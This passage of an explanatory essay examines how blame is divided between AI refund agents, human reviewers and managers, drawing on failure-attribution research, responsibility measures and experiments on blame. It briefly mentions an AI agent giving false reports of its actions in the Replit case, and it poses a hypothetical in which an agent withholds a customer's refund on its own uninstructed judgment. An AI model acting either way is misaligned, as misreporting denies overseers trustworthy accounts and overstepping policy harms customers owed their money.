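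| Time spent | How long the reviewer had the case open, and which documents they opened | Whether a proper check was possible |

The information shown to the reviewer is easy to lose because the order record can change after the decision. If the warehouse corrects a purchase date a week later, an investigator who opens the order will see the corrected date and may conclude that the reviewer ignored it.

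The time a reviewer spends on a case is stronger evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did. A reviewer who approved a refund after four seconds can't have read three documents, but one who had the file open for two minutes may have been reading it or doing something else. Logging someone's working day in this much detail is also intrusive, so the retailer has good reason to restrict who can see the log.

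The record of the agent's actions should come from the order and payment systems rather than from the agent itself, because agents can give false reports, as one did in the Replit case.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the missing items matter. The researchers assembled 220 failed runs from three systems of AI agents and logged what each component received as well as what it produced. AI models then read the logs and named the component and step responsible for each failure. With complete logs, the best method that only read them named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the background information about the task and the system, its accuracy fell to 54% for components and 17% for steps. The study covered only AI components, but the reviewer's decision is just as hard to judge without knowing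 what was on the screen.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Reading logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work on a task together. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the "decisive error" in each log. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, with the later steps adjusted to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments.

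Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to a language model. Their headline results, 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step, came from different methods. The model named the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, but it then named the right step in only about 9% of cases, which is worse than guessing at random (about 12%). When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, it named the right step in 14.2% of cases but the right agent in only 32%. In the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, all the methods almost always failed to find the step.

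The methods' totals for each agent were more reliable than their verdicts on individual failures. In the one hand-designed system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A manager could therefore use such a tool to decide which agent needs work, but it would be reckless to use it to settle a single complaint.

Later methods do considerably better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, first map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and the system reports at step 19 that they have five films in common, when the right answer is six. The table contained the missing film but the comparison left it out, so the method attributes the failure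 to step 16.

With the best of three AI models, this method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When cases and the right step in 52.7%. When the same model was given the whole log at once, the figures were 62.5% and 17.9%. Much of the improvement in identifying steps therefore seems to come from the method rather than from newer models. These are the developers' own results.

Deng and colleagues report a much higher step accuracy, 80.3%, on part of Who&When Pro, a newer collection. According to *ReCast* (2026), a paper on another attribution method, its makers injected an error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with known causes.

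However, injected errors can be too easy to spot, just as planted refunds can be. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. A simple classifier found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps from the wording of each step's reasoning, without comparing steps. In one system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error. AI models trained on that system's logs scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so DeFA, which also uses models without it, may not be badly affected. But the retailer's errors will occur naturally, so 52.7% is the better guide to how well such a tool could work for the retailer.

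The scores also depend on what counts as the right answer. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues do the same, except when a later component was supposed to catch that mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice, they attribute the failure to the verifier, because until then the system could still have recovered.

At the refund desk, the agent proposes a wrongful refund and the reviewer approves it. Zhang and colleagues' rule places the failure at the agent's proposal, while Chen and colleagues' rule, if it applied to people, would place it at the reviewer's approval. The rules differ on what a checker's role requires, so a better log wouldn't settle where the failure lies.

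*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several steps that cause a failure and calls for a reason and a better action for each. This approach is probably more useful to a retailer that wants to prevent another bad refund, since both the agent's rules and the reviewer's screen may need changing.

### Running the case again

Someone who only reads a log has to guess what would have happened if a step had been different. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to a saved state, change only the suspected part of what the agent had seen, and let the system continue.

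Suppose the manager suspects that the agent refused a valid claim because the customer had used the word "fraud" in an earlier message. The retailer could run the case 20 times with the original message and 20 times with that word replaced, which would give much better evidence than a plausible reading of the log. It needs repeated runs because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent refuses 18 times with the word and 3 times without it, the word raised the chance of a refusal from about 15% to about 90%.

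Restoring the earlier state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states, using a fixed program instead of an AI model and tools that sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved states omitted the program's place in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that as well, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

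An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have missed the problem. None of the differences changed the final result of a run, though, and the test didn't measure how they would affect a real AI agent. The gains from rerunning can also be modest. When Chen and colleagues allowed it, accuracy in finding the responsible step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### The person's share of a decision

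An investigator may know exactly where a decision went wrong without knowing how much of the decision was the person's own. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, developed a way to measure this. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies their measure to a dairy in Israel.

The measure uses entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is easier to predict and has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. If X is the person's action and p(x) is the probability of each possible action, then:

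H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let Y be the system's classification, such as "empty" or "not empty". H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the person's action that remains for someone who already knows Y. The person's share is the part of the original uncertainty that remains:

Human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

If the person always does what the system indicates, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the person's actions have no statistical connection with the system's output, knowing the output doesn't help at all and the share is 1. (The numerator also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about both together minus the uncertainty about the system's output. The dairy paper misprints the last term as H(X).)

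At the dairy, a sensor alerts the control room when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor develops a short circuit and reports a container as empty when it still holds milk. If the operator then flushes the container, the detergent ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can instead climb up and look inside, which takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alarm was right.

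The 30 containers together produce about 3,900 true alarms and one false alarm in a working month, according to the dairy's figures. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. But false alarms are so rare that even when an operator believes the container still has milk, the alarm is 99.8% likely to be right. In that case, obeying the alarm costs about 11 shekels on average, and checking costs about 748. Checking would cost less than obeying only if the operator's memory were right more than 99.8% of the time. The best policy is therefore always to obey, which makes H(X|Y) zero and means that, by this measure, the operator contributes nothing to the decision.

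The share of zero applies to an ideal operator. Real operators sometimes check, so their share is above zero, although on these figures checking costs the dairy money.

Douer and colleagues then asked five people at the dairy about an imagined operator who acts on a false alarm and ruins 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the imagined operator bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality assurance manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker all thought the operator was fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator took time to check an alarm that turned out to be right, and three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal, which is fair with one person per role.

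The four who blamed the operator for the ruined milk had some grounds for doing so. In the story, the shift manager had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours. The shift supervisor who answered the questions said that the operator could have called to ask. Calling would have been much easier than going to the container, but the calculation includes only the options of obeying the alarm or inspecting the container. A share of zero therefore doesn't prove that the operator did everything they should have. But the sensors raise 144 alarms a day, and nobody could call about all of them. Showing the time of the last filling next to each alarm would have been better, and that is the display designer's responsibility.

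The refund reviewer, who overturns 49 of the original agent's 1,000 proposals, has a larger share. Suppose the agent proposes as many approvals as refusals, and the reviewer overturns 4.9% of each. Someone who hasn't seen the proposal can't predict whether the shop will pay, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who has seen it is left with:

H(X|Y) = −0.049 log₂ 0.049 − 0.951 log₂ 0.951 ≈ 0.28

The reviewer's share is therefore about 0.28. The table compares this reviewer with others, assuming that the agent's errors also divide evenly between approvals and refusals.

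| Reviewer | Proposals overturned | Wrong decisions after review | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every proposal | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| The reviewer in the example | 49 | 39 | 0.28 |
| Overturns 4.9% at random | 49 | 94 | 0.28 |
| Overturns the agent's 50 errors and nothing else | 50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin for each refund | 500 | 500 | 1 |

A perfect reviewer and one who overturns proposals at random have almost the same share, and a reviewer who decides by coin flip has the highest. The share measures how independent a person's decisions are of the system's output, not how good they are. It also depends on the mix of cases. If 80% of the proposals were approvals, the same overturning rate would give a share of 0.36.

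A share close to zero is still worth noticing, but the manager cannot interpret it before a check with planted errors. The same is true of a low count of overturned decisions.

### How much difference a choice made

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal measure of blameworthiness in 2018. It compares what someone did with something else they could have done. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, build on it with a simple formula in which a is the action and a′ is the alternative:

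Blameworthiness = max{0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′)}

An action is blameworthy to the extent that it makes the bad outcome more likely than the alternative would have. If it makes the outcome less likely, its blameworthiness is zero.

Suppose a reviewer approves a proposal unread when they could have read it. The AI agent that wrote it is wrong in 5% of cases, and reading catches 60% of its errors. Before anyone knows whether the proposal is wrong, approving it unread raises the chance of an uncorrected AI error from 2% to 5%, a difference of 3 percentage points. If an investigator already knows that the proposal was wrong, the difference is 60 percentage points, because reading it would have left a 40% chance that the error went through and not reading it made that certain.

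Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Blame for a choice should depend on what the person knew or should have known at the time, so the 3 points are the fairer measure of the decision not to read. The 60 points show how much that decision mattered in a case that happened to go wrong. A retailer that relies on the larger number punishes the reviewer partly for bad luck. The smaller number still matters, because a reviewer who approves all 1,000 proposals unread lets through 30 more of the agent's errors a day than one who reads them.

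The figure is higher if the reviewer had reason to be suspicious. Suppose half of all proposals with a blurred receipt are wrong, and reading them still catches 60% of the errors. Approving such a proposal unread then raises the chance of an uncorrected error from 20% to 50%.

The result also depends on which outcome counts as bad. Reviewers who read the proposals overturn some correct ones. If any wrong decision counts as the bad outcome, reading leads to one in 3.9% of cases and approving unread in 5%, so the difference shrinks to 1.1 percentage points. With the better agent, which is right 99% of the time, approving unread leads to a wrong decision in 1% of cases and reading in about 2.4%, so the formula gives a blameworthiness of zero for not reading. A reviewer who didn't know this and skipped the reading out of laziness would still have neglected a duty, but the formula covers only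 the part of blame that depends on likely consequences.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also reduce blame according to the expected cost of the alternative. Qi and colleagues do this by multiplying the result by a factor above 0 and at most 1 that depends on the expected cost of each option, but they leave open how to set it. Spending two minutes reading to check a £5,000 refund takes little effort. But a reviewer who must clear 1,000 refunds in a shift can read one properly only by neglecting several others, which is a reason to reduce the reviewer's blame substantially. In that case it makes more sense to apply the formula to the manager, and compare hiring one reviewer with hiring six.

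### Dividing one outcome among several parties

Meir Friedenberg and Halpern extended the approach to groups in 2019. Qi and colleagues explain that the pair calculate the group's blameworthiness and then divide it among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out what a group produces together. A member's Shapley value is the average change it makes by joining the group, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

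Suppose a wrongful refund needed both the agent's proposal and the reviewer's approval. The refund happens only when the second party joins, and each party is second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/2. If the refund also needed the manager's decision to let one person approve large sums, three parties can join in six orders. Each is last in two of them, so each gets 1/3.

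The reviewer's share fell from a half to a third because the investigator counted the manager, although the refund and the reviewer's conduct were the same in both calculations. If the provider's model was also necessary and the investigator counts the provider separately, each share falls to a quarter. A company could therefore make someone's share look small by counting more contributors.

The shares also don't reflect fault. A reviewer who was deceived by a skilled forgery gets the same one-third share as one who never opened the file. The shares are best read as measures of causal responsibility, and even then they depend on there being a fixed total to divide, which many philosophers would dispute.

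The method is more helpful when an outcome has more causes than it needs. Suppose two reviewers both approve the refund, and either approval would have been enough. The shop would still have paid if only one of them had refused, so a test based only on whether the outcome would have happened anyway holds neither responsible. The Shapley value gives each reviewer 1/6 and the agent 2/3, because the refund needed the agent's proposal but only one of the approvals. However, the agent, which can't be blameworthy, now has the largest share, and the method doesn't determine who should answer for that share.

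### What the person would have decided alone

Qi and colleagues object that Shapley values tend to assign more blame to whoever contributes more, which may not match people's intuitions about joint work. The paper they cite for this is about explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, so it is weak support for a claim about blame. But the problem is easy to see at the refund desk, where an agent that does nearly all the work would tend to get most of the blame.

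Their alternative uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each part of a system depends on the others. One can change a part of the model and calculate what would have happened. In their main example, an AI system decides alone when it is confident and flags the case for a person when it isn't. They compare this with having the person decide every case.

An error is "avoidable" if the person deciding alone would not have made it, and "inevitable" if the person would have made it too. Qi and colleagues assign avoidable errors to the AI system and whoever designed the flagging. They do the same with inevitable errors that the system failed to flag. Only inevitable errors that the system did flag go to the person. (The paper's conclusion applies the distinction between flagged and unflagged cases to the avoidable errors instead, which contradicts its own definitions.)

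One test of this method involved detecting pneumonia in a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays. No doctors took part; a weaker image classifier stood in for the AI system and a stronger one for the doctor. Together they made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable and 85 inevitable. The weaker classifier had flagged only 2 of the inevitable ones, so the stand-in doctor was responsible for 2 of the 158 errors.

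In the other 83 inevitable errors, flagging the case would have changed nothing, because the "doctor" would also have got it wrong. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI system and the designer responsible, because they think a system should always consider whether asking a person could reduce the risk of error. A measure of causal contribution would not count this failure. A hospital might well take the same view of a junior doctor who didn't call a senior colleague about a difficult scan, even if the colleague would also have missed the pneumonia.

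The overall scores are less convincing. Qi and colleagues' definition of blameworthiness requires a difference in probabilities, but they treat a fall in the system's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases) from 0.896 to 0.831 as the blameworthiness of using the combination. In an essay-marking example, they replaced one of two human markers with GPT-4. Agreement between the combined marks and the original human marks was 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement. They report the shortfall, 0.522, as blameworthiness, which treats the original human marks as correct by definition.

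The rules for individual errors can also be unfair to the person. If an X-ray is too unclear for anyone to read, a doctor who misreads it may have done nothing wrong, but under these rules the doctor is responsible once the system flags it.

A more common problem arises when the system influences the person reviewing its cases. Suppose the refund agent hands a doubtful case to the reviewer with a recommendation to refuse. The reviewer would have paid without the recommendation, but follows it. Automation bias leads to this kind of error. Under Qi and colleagues' definition, the error is avoidable, so it is attributed to the agent and the designer of the flagging, even though the flagging worked and the reviewer made the final decision.

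Applying the scheme to real staff also requires finding out what a person would have decided alone. The retailer could give the file, without the agent's recommendation, to several reviewers who haven't seen it before. If they disagree, the case was hard and the original reviewer deserves some leniency. If nearly all of them would have paid the refund, the original reviewer was either misled by the recommendation or not paying attention, and the log of time spent and documents opened may help the retailer tell which.

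## Whom people actually hold responsible

Colleagues and customers often decide whom to blame without reading any logs. Their judgments matter even when they are wrong, because a refund reviewer can lose a promotion or a job over them. Accident histories suggest that too much blame falls on the person nearest to a failure, but the results of experiments and surveys are more mixed.

### The person nearest to the failure

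The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, despite having had limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

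One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Some pumps stopped and the reactor shut itself down, as intended. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the control system signalled the valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light didn't show the valve's position. Another instrument seemed to show that the cooling system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

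The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that inappropriate action by the operators was the main factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. The operators could have stopped the leak earlier by closing a second valve on the same pipe, as they eventually did, but they didn't know they needed to because the control room gave them misleading information. A refund reviewer is in a similar position when the screen shows "damage confirmed" above an unreadable photograph.

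The case shows that a careful official inquiry can put the operators' actions at the centre of an accident that misleading instruments helped to cause. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea. The commission didn't blame only the operators. It also criticised their training, the design of the control room, the plant's management and the federal regulator. The plant's automation followed fixed rules, so the case can't show how people judge someone who works with an AI system. To find that out, researchers need to compare how people judge the same failure in two teams, one with an AI system and one without.

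### An AI teammate or a human one

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in four experiments with 1,801 people from an online research panel. In the first, 302 participants imagined working for a lender in a team of two that approved loans and set the amounts. Their teammate was a human colleague for some participants and an AI system for the rest. All of them then read that customers had complained of discriminatory lending and that an internal audit had found their team responsible. The scenario didn't indicate which member had made the mistake. Participants rated their own responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible").

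Participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 47.8 on average, and those with a human teammate 40.8. The later experiments used three sliders to divide responsibility between the two team members, and some participants judged another employee instead of themselves. In the table, a higher score means more responsibility for the human employee, and the effect size, d, is the difference measured in standard deviations.

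| Participants | The team's mistake | Employee judged | Score with AI teammate | Score with human teammate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 602 | Falsified financial data, leading to excessive loans | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| (same experiment) | Wrong file numbers, leading to overtime for another team | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
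| 296 | Loans that clients couldn't repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 601 | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| (same experiment) | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

(The paper's summary table gives 65.59 instead of 64.59 for the falsified data, but 64.59 fits the reported effect size.)

Participants held the human teammate more responsible than the AI system every time, even for a filing error. This is surprising because earlier research found that people readily blame algorithms, and because participants could have protected themselves by blaming the AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy. They think people see an AI system as confined by its instructions and its place in the organisation, so they see the human teammate as the one who was free to act differently.

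The second experiment tested this explanation. Participants rated which team member had more autonomy, and the human employee scored about 71 beside an AI system and about 53 beside another person. In the statistical analysis, this perception accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points (44%) by which the AI teammate raised the employee's responsibility. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, and they asked about it after participants had assigned responsibility. Participants who had just put most of the responsibility on the employee may have rated the employee as more autonomous to be consistent. A stronger test, which Nyilasy and colleagues suggest for future work, would be to describe the AI system as free to decide in some scenarios and tightly restricted in others.

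The results didn't support two other explanations. An AI teammate didn't make participants feel that their worth as employees was more threatened, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. Participants thought the AI system had less of a mind than a human colleague, for instance less ability to tell right from wrong, but this didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer because the scenarios gave no reason to hold either party more responsible. That is reasonable for two human colleagues, but less obviously so for a person and an AI system, because if "responsible" means blameworthy, it may not apply to the system at all. On that view, participants gave the AI system too much responsibility, about 35 points out of 100 when they judged someone else.

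The sliders let participants divide responsibility only between an employee and a teammate, so those who blamed the bank for giving loan decisions to a badly tested system couldn't say so. This limits how far the experiments support Elish's claim that the nearest person takes blame that belongs to designers and managers further away. The sliders also meant that giving one party more responsibility gave the other less. When participants in the drone experiment rated each party separately, those who felt less responsible did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible.

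All four experiments concern imagined loan decisions, and the researchers didn't register their predictions in advance. Still, the effect appeared in four separate samples. Employers can expect that pairing someone with an AI system will make that person look more responsible for the pair's mistakes, at least when nobody knows which of the two made them.

### When the AI system is called an employee

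Some companies describe their AI agents as staff, with names, job titles and performance targets. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The researchers then tested whether describing an agent as staff changes how managers check its work.

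Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget reports. One group read that they had produced the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the documents came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. A third read that they came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same for every group. Of the managers surveyed, 857 took part and 813 passed an attention check.

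Afterwards, the managers could ask for another reviewer. Nearly all did when nothing was at stake, so the researchers repeated the question with tickets at stake. Managers who asked would gain three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lose three if they had caught more. The managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leadership, the AI system and others.

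The table shows the results for drafts that came from an "AI employee", with the results for an AI tool in brackets.

| Outcome | All managers | Firms without AI agents on the chart | Firms with AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (F1 score) | −0.004 (0.48) | +0.015 (0.49) | −0.069 (0.44) |
| Share of errors caught | −0.4 points (41%) | +1.5 points (42%) | −7.1 points (37%) |
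| Asked for another reviewer, with tickets at stake | +2.6 points (46%) | −3.1 points (45%) | +22.1 points (50%) |
| Accountability given to oneself | −1.7 points (59%) | +0.5 points (62%) | −9.3 points (51%) |
| Accountability given to the AI system | +3.2 points (14%) | +1.7 points (12%) | +8.4 points (19%) |

In the full sample, the changes were small and none was statistically significant at the 5% level. The effects were larger among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their charts. The paper's abstract gives a 16% reduction in these managers' error catching due to the label, but that figure is the fall in their F1 score, which also counts false alarms. Their catch rate fell by 7.1 percentage points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%. Their requests for another reviewer rose by 44%, and accountability moved from the manager towards the AI system.

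The extra requests for help may have been justified. Most managers had caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right choice under the ticket rules. Wiles and colleagues estimate that the label made managers in these firms about 17 points more likely to decide correctly whether to ask, even though they checked the documents less well.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat a tool's output as their own work and an employee's output as someone else's. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares calling AI an employee to calling a spreadsheet Steve, which might lead someone to start believing that Steve made the mistake. One manager the researchers interviewed said that nobody would give the AI a low performance review, but that its errors are "on the technology", not the person.

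### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so differences within these firms can reasonably be attributed to what the managers read. But the group is small. If the survey's 23% also held among the managers who finished, it had fewer than 200 people, or about 60 for each description. The label's effect on the F1 score differs by 0.084 between the two kinds of firm, with a standard error of 0.039. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true gap could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The evidence is stronger for a gap in requests for review and weaker for a gap in accountability, which is significant only at the 10% level.

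Firms were not randomly assigned to put AI agents on their organization charts. Those that do are more often very large, and their managers are more often lower-level and more enthusiastic about AI. Any of these differences might explain why the label matters in those firms. Wiles and colleagues tested daily AI use, the technology industry and firm size as explanations, and none reproduced the whole pattern. However, in firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the label shifted about 5.5 points of accountability to the AI system but barely changed review accuracy. Managers may therefore come to see an AI system as more accountable without checking its work less carefully.

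The subgroup result is also weaker evidence if the researchers found it afterwards rather than predicting it, since a search through enough subgroups will usually turn up something. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists error detection, requests for review and several attitudes among the main outcomes. It doesn't list perceived accountability or the subgroup of firms with AI agents on their organization charts, though the full analysis plan, which isn't public, may mention both. The researchers also didn't balance the three groups by whether firms had agents on their charts. The paper, a preliminary draft from March 2026, does give a theoretical reason to expect the effect in these firms, where "AI employee" is a real category rather than a phrase in an experiment.

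The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had used the tool themselves and had only recently started using it. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were told that it had been on the team for six months and had drafted the documents itself. A manager might reasonably feel more accountable for something they produced, and might check a new tool more carefully than an assistant with six months' service. Isolating the label's effect would require holding the length of service and the manager's part in the drafting constant.

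The result justifies repeating the experiment with more managers from such firms, but it can't reliably predict how many errors a particular reviewer will miss. The retailer should still hesitate before listing its refund agent as staff. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that the label made managers more eager to adopt AI, so the retailer would be taking a risk for little apparent benefit.

### What managers say when someone asks them

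Surveys address the question more directly. The latest is Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report*, which the Wharton business school's Human-AI Research group and the consultancy GBK Collective published in October 2026. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, more than 1,000 business leaders took part. When asked who is responsible for a serious mistake by an AI system, roughly 25% named the employee using it, roughly 25% the employee's manager and roughly 25% the firm's risk team. About one in ten blamed the vendor, and about one in ten didn't know.

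Press accounts paraphrase the question differently, and the wording matters. Entrepreneur refers to "consequential" errors by AI systems. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, in *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, refers to a significant mistake by a chatbot and asks who *should* bear responsibility. An employee who copies a chatbot's wrong answer into a letter has a different role from one whose AI agent sends the letter by itself. The percentages are good evidence that business leaders disagree, but they don't show which sense of "responsible" the leaders had in mind.

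Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between workplaces. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that 48% of the managers let AI carry out work once a person has approved it, and 35% use it for suggestions or drafts while people make the final decision. The other 17% let it act autonomously, with monitoring or checks on a sample of its work. Managers in the first group can picture an employee who approved the work, but those in the last group may have no such person to name. Comparing each manager's answer with how their company uses AI would show how much of the disagreement comes from these differences.

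An incident at a large US retailer shows how each of the three popular answers could be right. Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, described it to Bloomberg, and Entrepreneur repeats the account. An employee set up an AI system to email customers automatically but made an error in its instructions. In less than six hours, over 18,000 people received false notices about refunds or cancelled orders. The employee made the mistake, but a manager may have let one person connect the system to live customer email without a test, and a risk team may have had no rule against it. Walter doesn't name the retailer, and Teramind has a commercial interest in stories about employees' mistakes, but the mistake is ordinary.

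Many companies haven't decided in advance who is responsible. Jeremy Korst, a partner at GBK Collective and co-author of the Wharton study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders about this, they most often say they have never thought about it.

Workers gave different answers in a survey by Asana, which sells work-management software. Startups Magazine reports that 20% blamed the end user for an AI agent's failure, 18% the IT team and 9% the person who created the agent. Another 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they didn't know. That is far more than the roughly one in ten of Wharton's business leaders who were unsure, but Asana's figure also includes people who answered "no one", so the gap may reflect the available answers as much as any difference between workers and their bosses.

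### Why the findings seem to conflict

In loan experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants attributed more responsibility to a human working with an AI system than to one working with a human colleague. In their main document experiment, Wiles and colleagues found that, in some firms, participants attributed less responsibility to the human when the AI system was called an employee than when it was called a tool. These findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons.

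Managers in Wiles and colleagues' third group, who thought a human subordinate had written the drafts, kept about 56% of the accountability. In firms without AI agents on the chart, replacing that subordinate with an AI employee raised the manager's share by about 4 points. This is consistent with the loan experiments, although the difference could easily be chance. In firms with agents on the chart, the estimates imply a fall of about 6 points. This is the only result that goes against the loan experiments, and it comes from the group with the least data.

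The managers' position may explain some of the remaining difference. In the loan scenarios, the two team members do the same job side by side, so observers look for whichever one had more freedom. A manager reviewing a subordinate's draft can say that it was the subordinate's job to get it right first. People can believe both that an AI system is less responsible than a colleague would be and that whoever writes a draft should answer for its errors.

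People also tend to hold themselves less responsible than they hold others. In the fourth loan experiment, participants gave "Jo", an employee in the scenario, about 8 to 10 points more than they gave themselves in the same position. At the dairy, the control-room operator was the only one of the five staff who thought an operator bore little responsibility for ruined milk. But the AI teammate raised the human's score by a similar amount whether participants judged Jo or themselves. Self-protection therefore affects how much responsibility people accept, but it doesn't explain why the studies disagree about the effect of an AI system.

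The timing of the question may matter more. Participants in the loan scenarios knew that an audit had already found their team at fault. The managers in the document experiment had just finished a review, and nobody had told them that an error had got through or hurt anyone. When asked whom they held accountable for "these documents", they may have thought about whose job it was to get them right. Wharton's respondents were not considering a particular incident and may have been thinking of a general policy.

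These differences could mean that describing an AI agent as a colleague weakens a manager's checking without protecting the manager from blame. Suppose a firm lists its agent as a colleague, and the manager who checks its work feels less accountable and catches fewer errors. If a missed error then harms a customer, outsiders would blame the manager, who could have acted differently, rather than the system, which seems bound by its instructions. This sequence is a conjecture, because none of these studies followed the same people from the review to the aftermath.

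## Who answers when the AI system makes the choice

Blame is easiest to assign when somebody could have acted differently, and much harder to assign when an AI system makes an important choice that nobody foresaw.

Suppose a customer's heater stops working in January and she asks the shop for her £120 back. The shop's AI refund agent finds a note in the order system that the heater's maker is short of money, and puts her refund on hold until the maker confirms that it will reimburse the shop. The shop owes her the money whatever the maker does, and the agent had no instruction to wait. The manager had tested the agent on thousands of old requests, and it had never done anything like this. The employee who reviews its work opens the file and sees "awaiting confirmation", a status the shop uses every day for good reasons. The customer spends three weeks in a cold flat. An auditor later finds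 no carelessness at the shop or at the agent's provider.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" dates from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, in which he asks who is responsible for what learning machines do. He thinks it unjust to hold people responsible when they don't meet the control and knowledge conditions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who has control. It describes what the machine will do, and an operator who then uses the machine accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

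Learning machines upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Engineers also can't inspect a neural network to see what it has learned, so they have to test it and watch what it does. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its designers must permit them. Matthias doesn't think human supervision solves the problem, because many of these machines work too fast for a person to follow or have more information than their supervisors.

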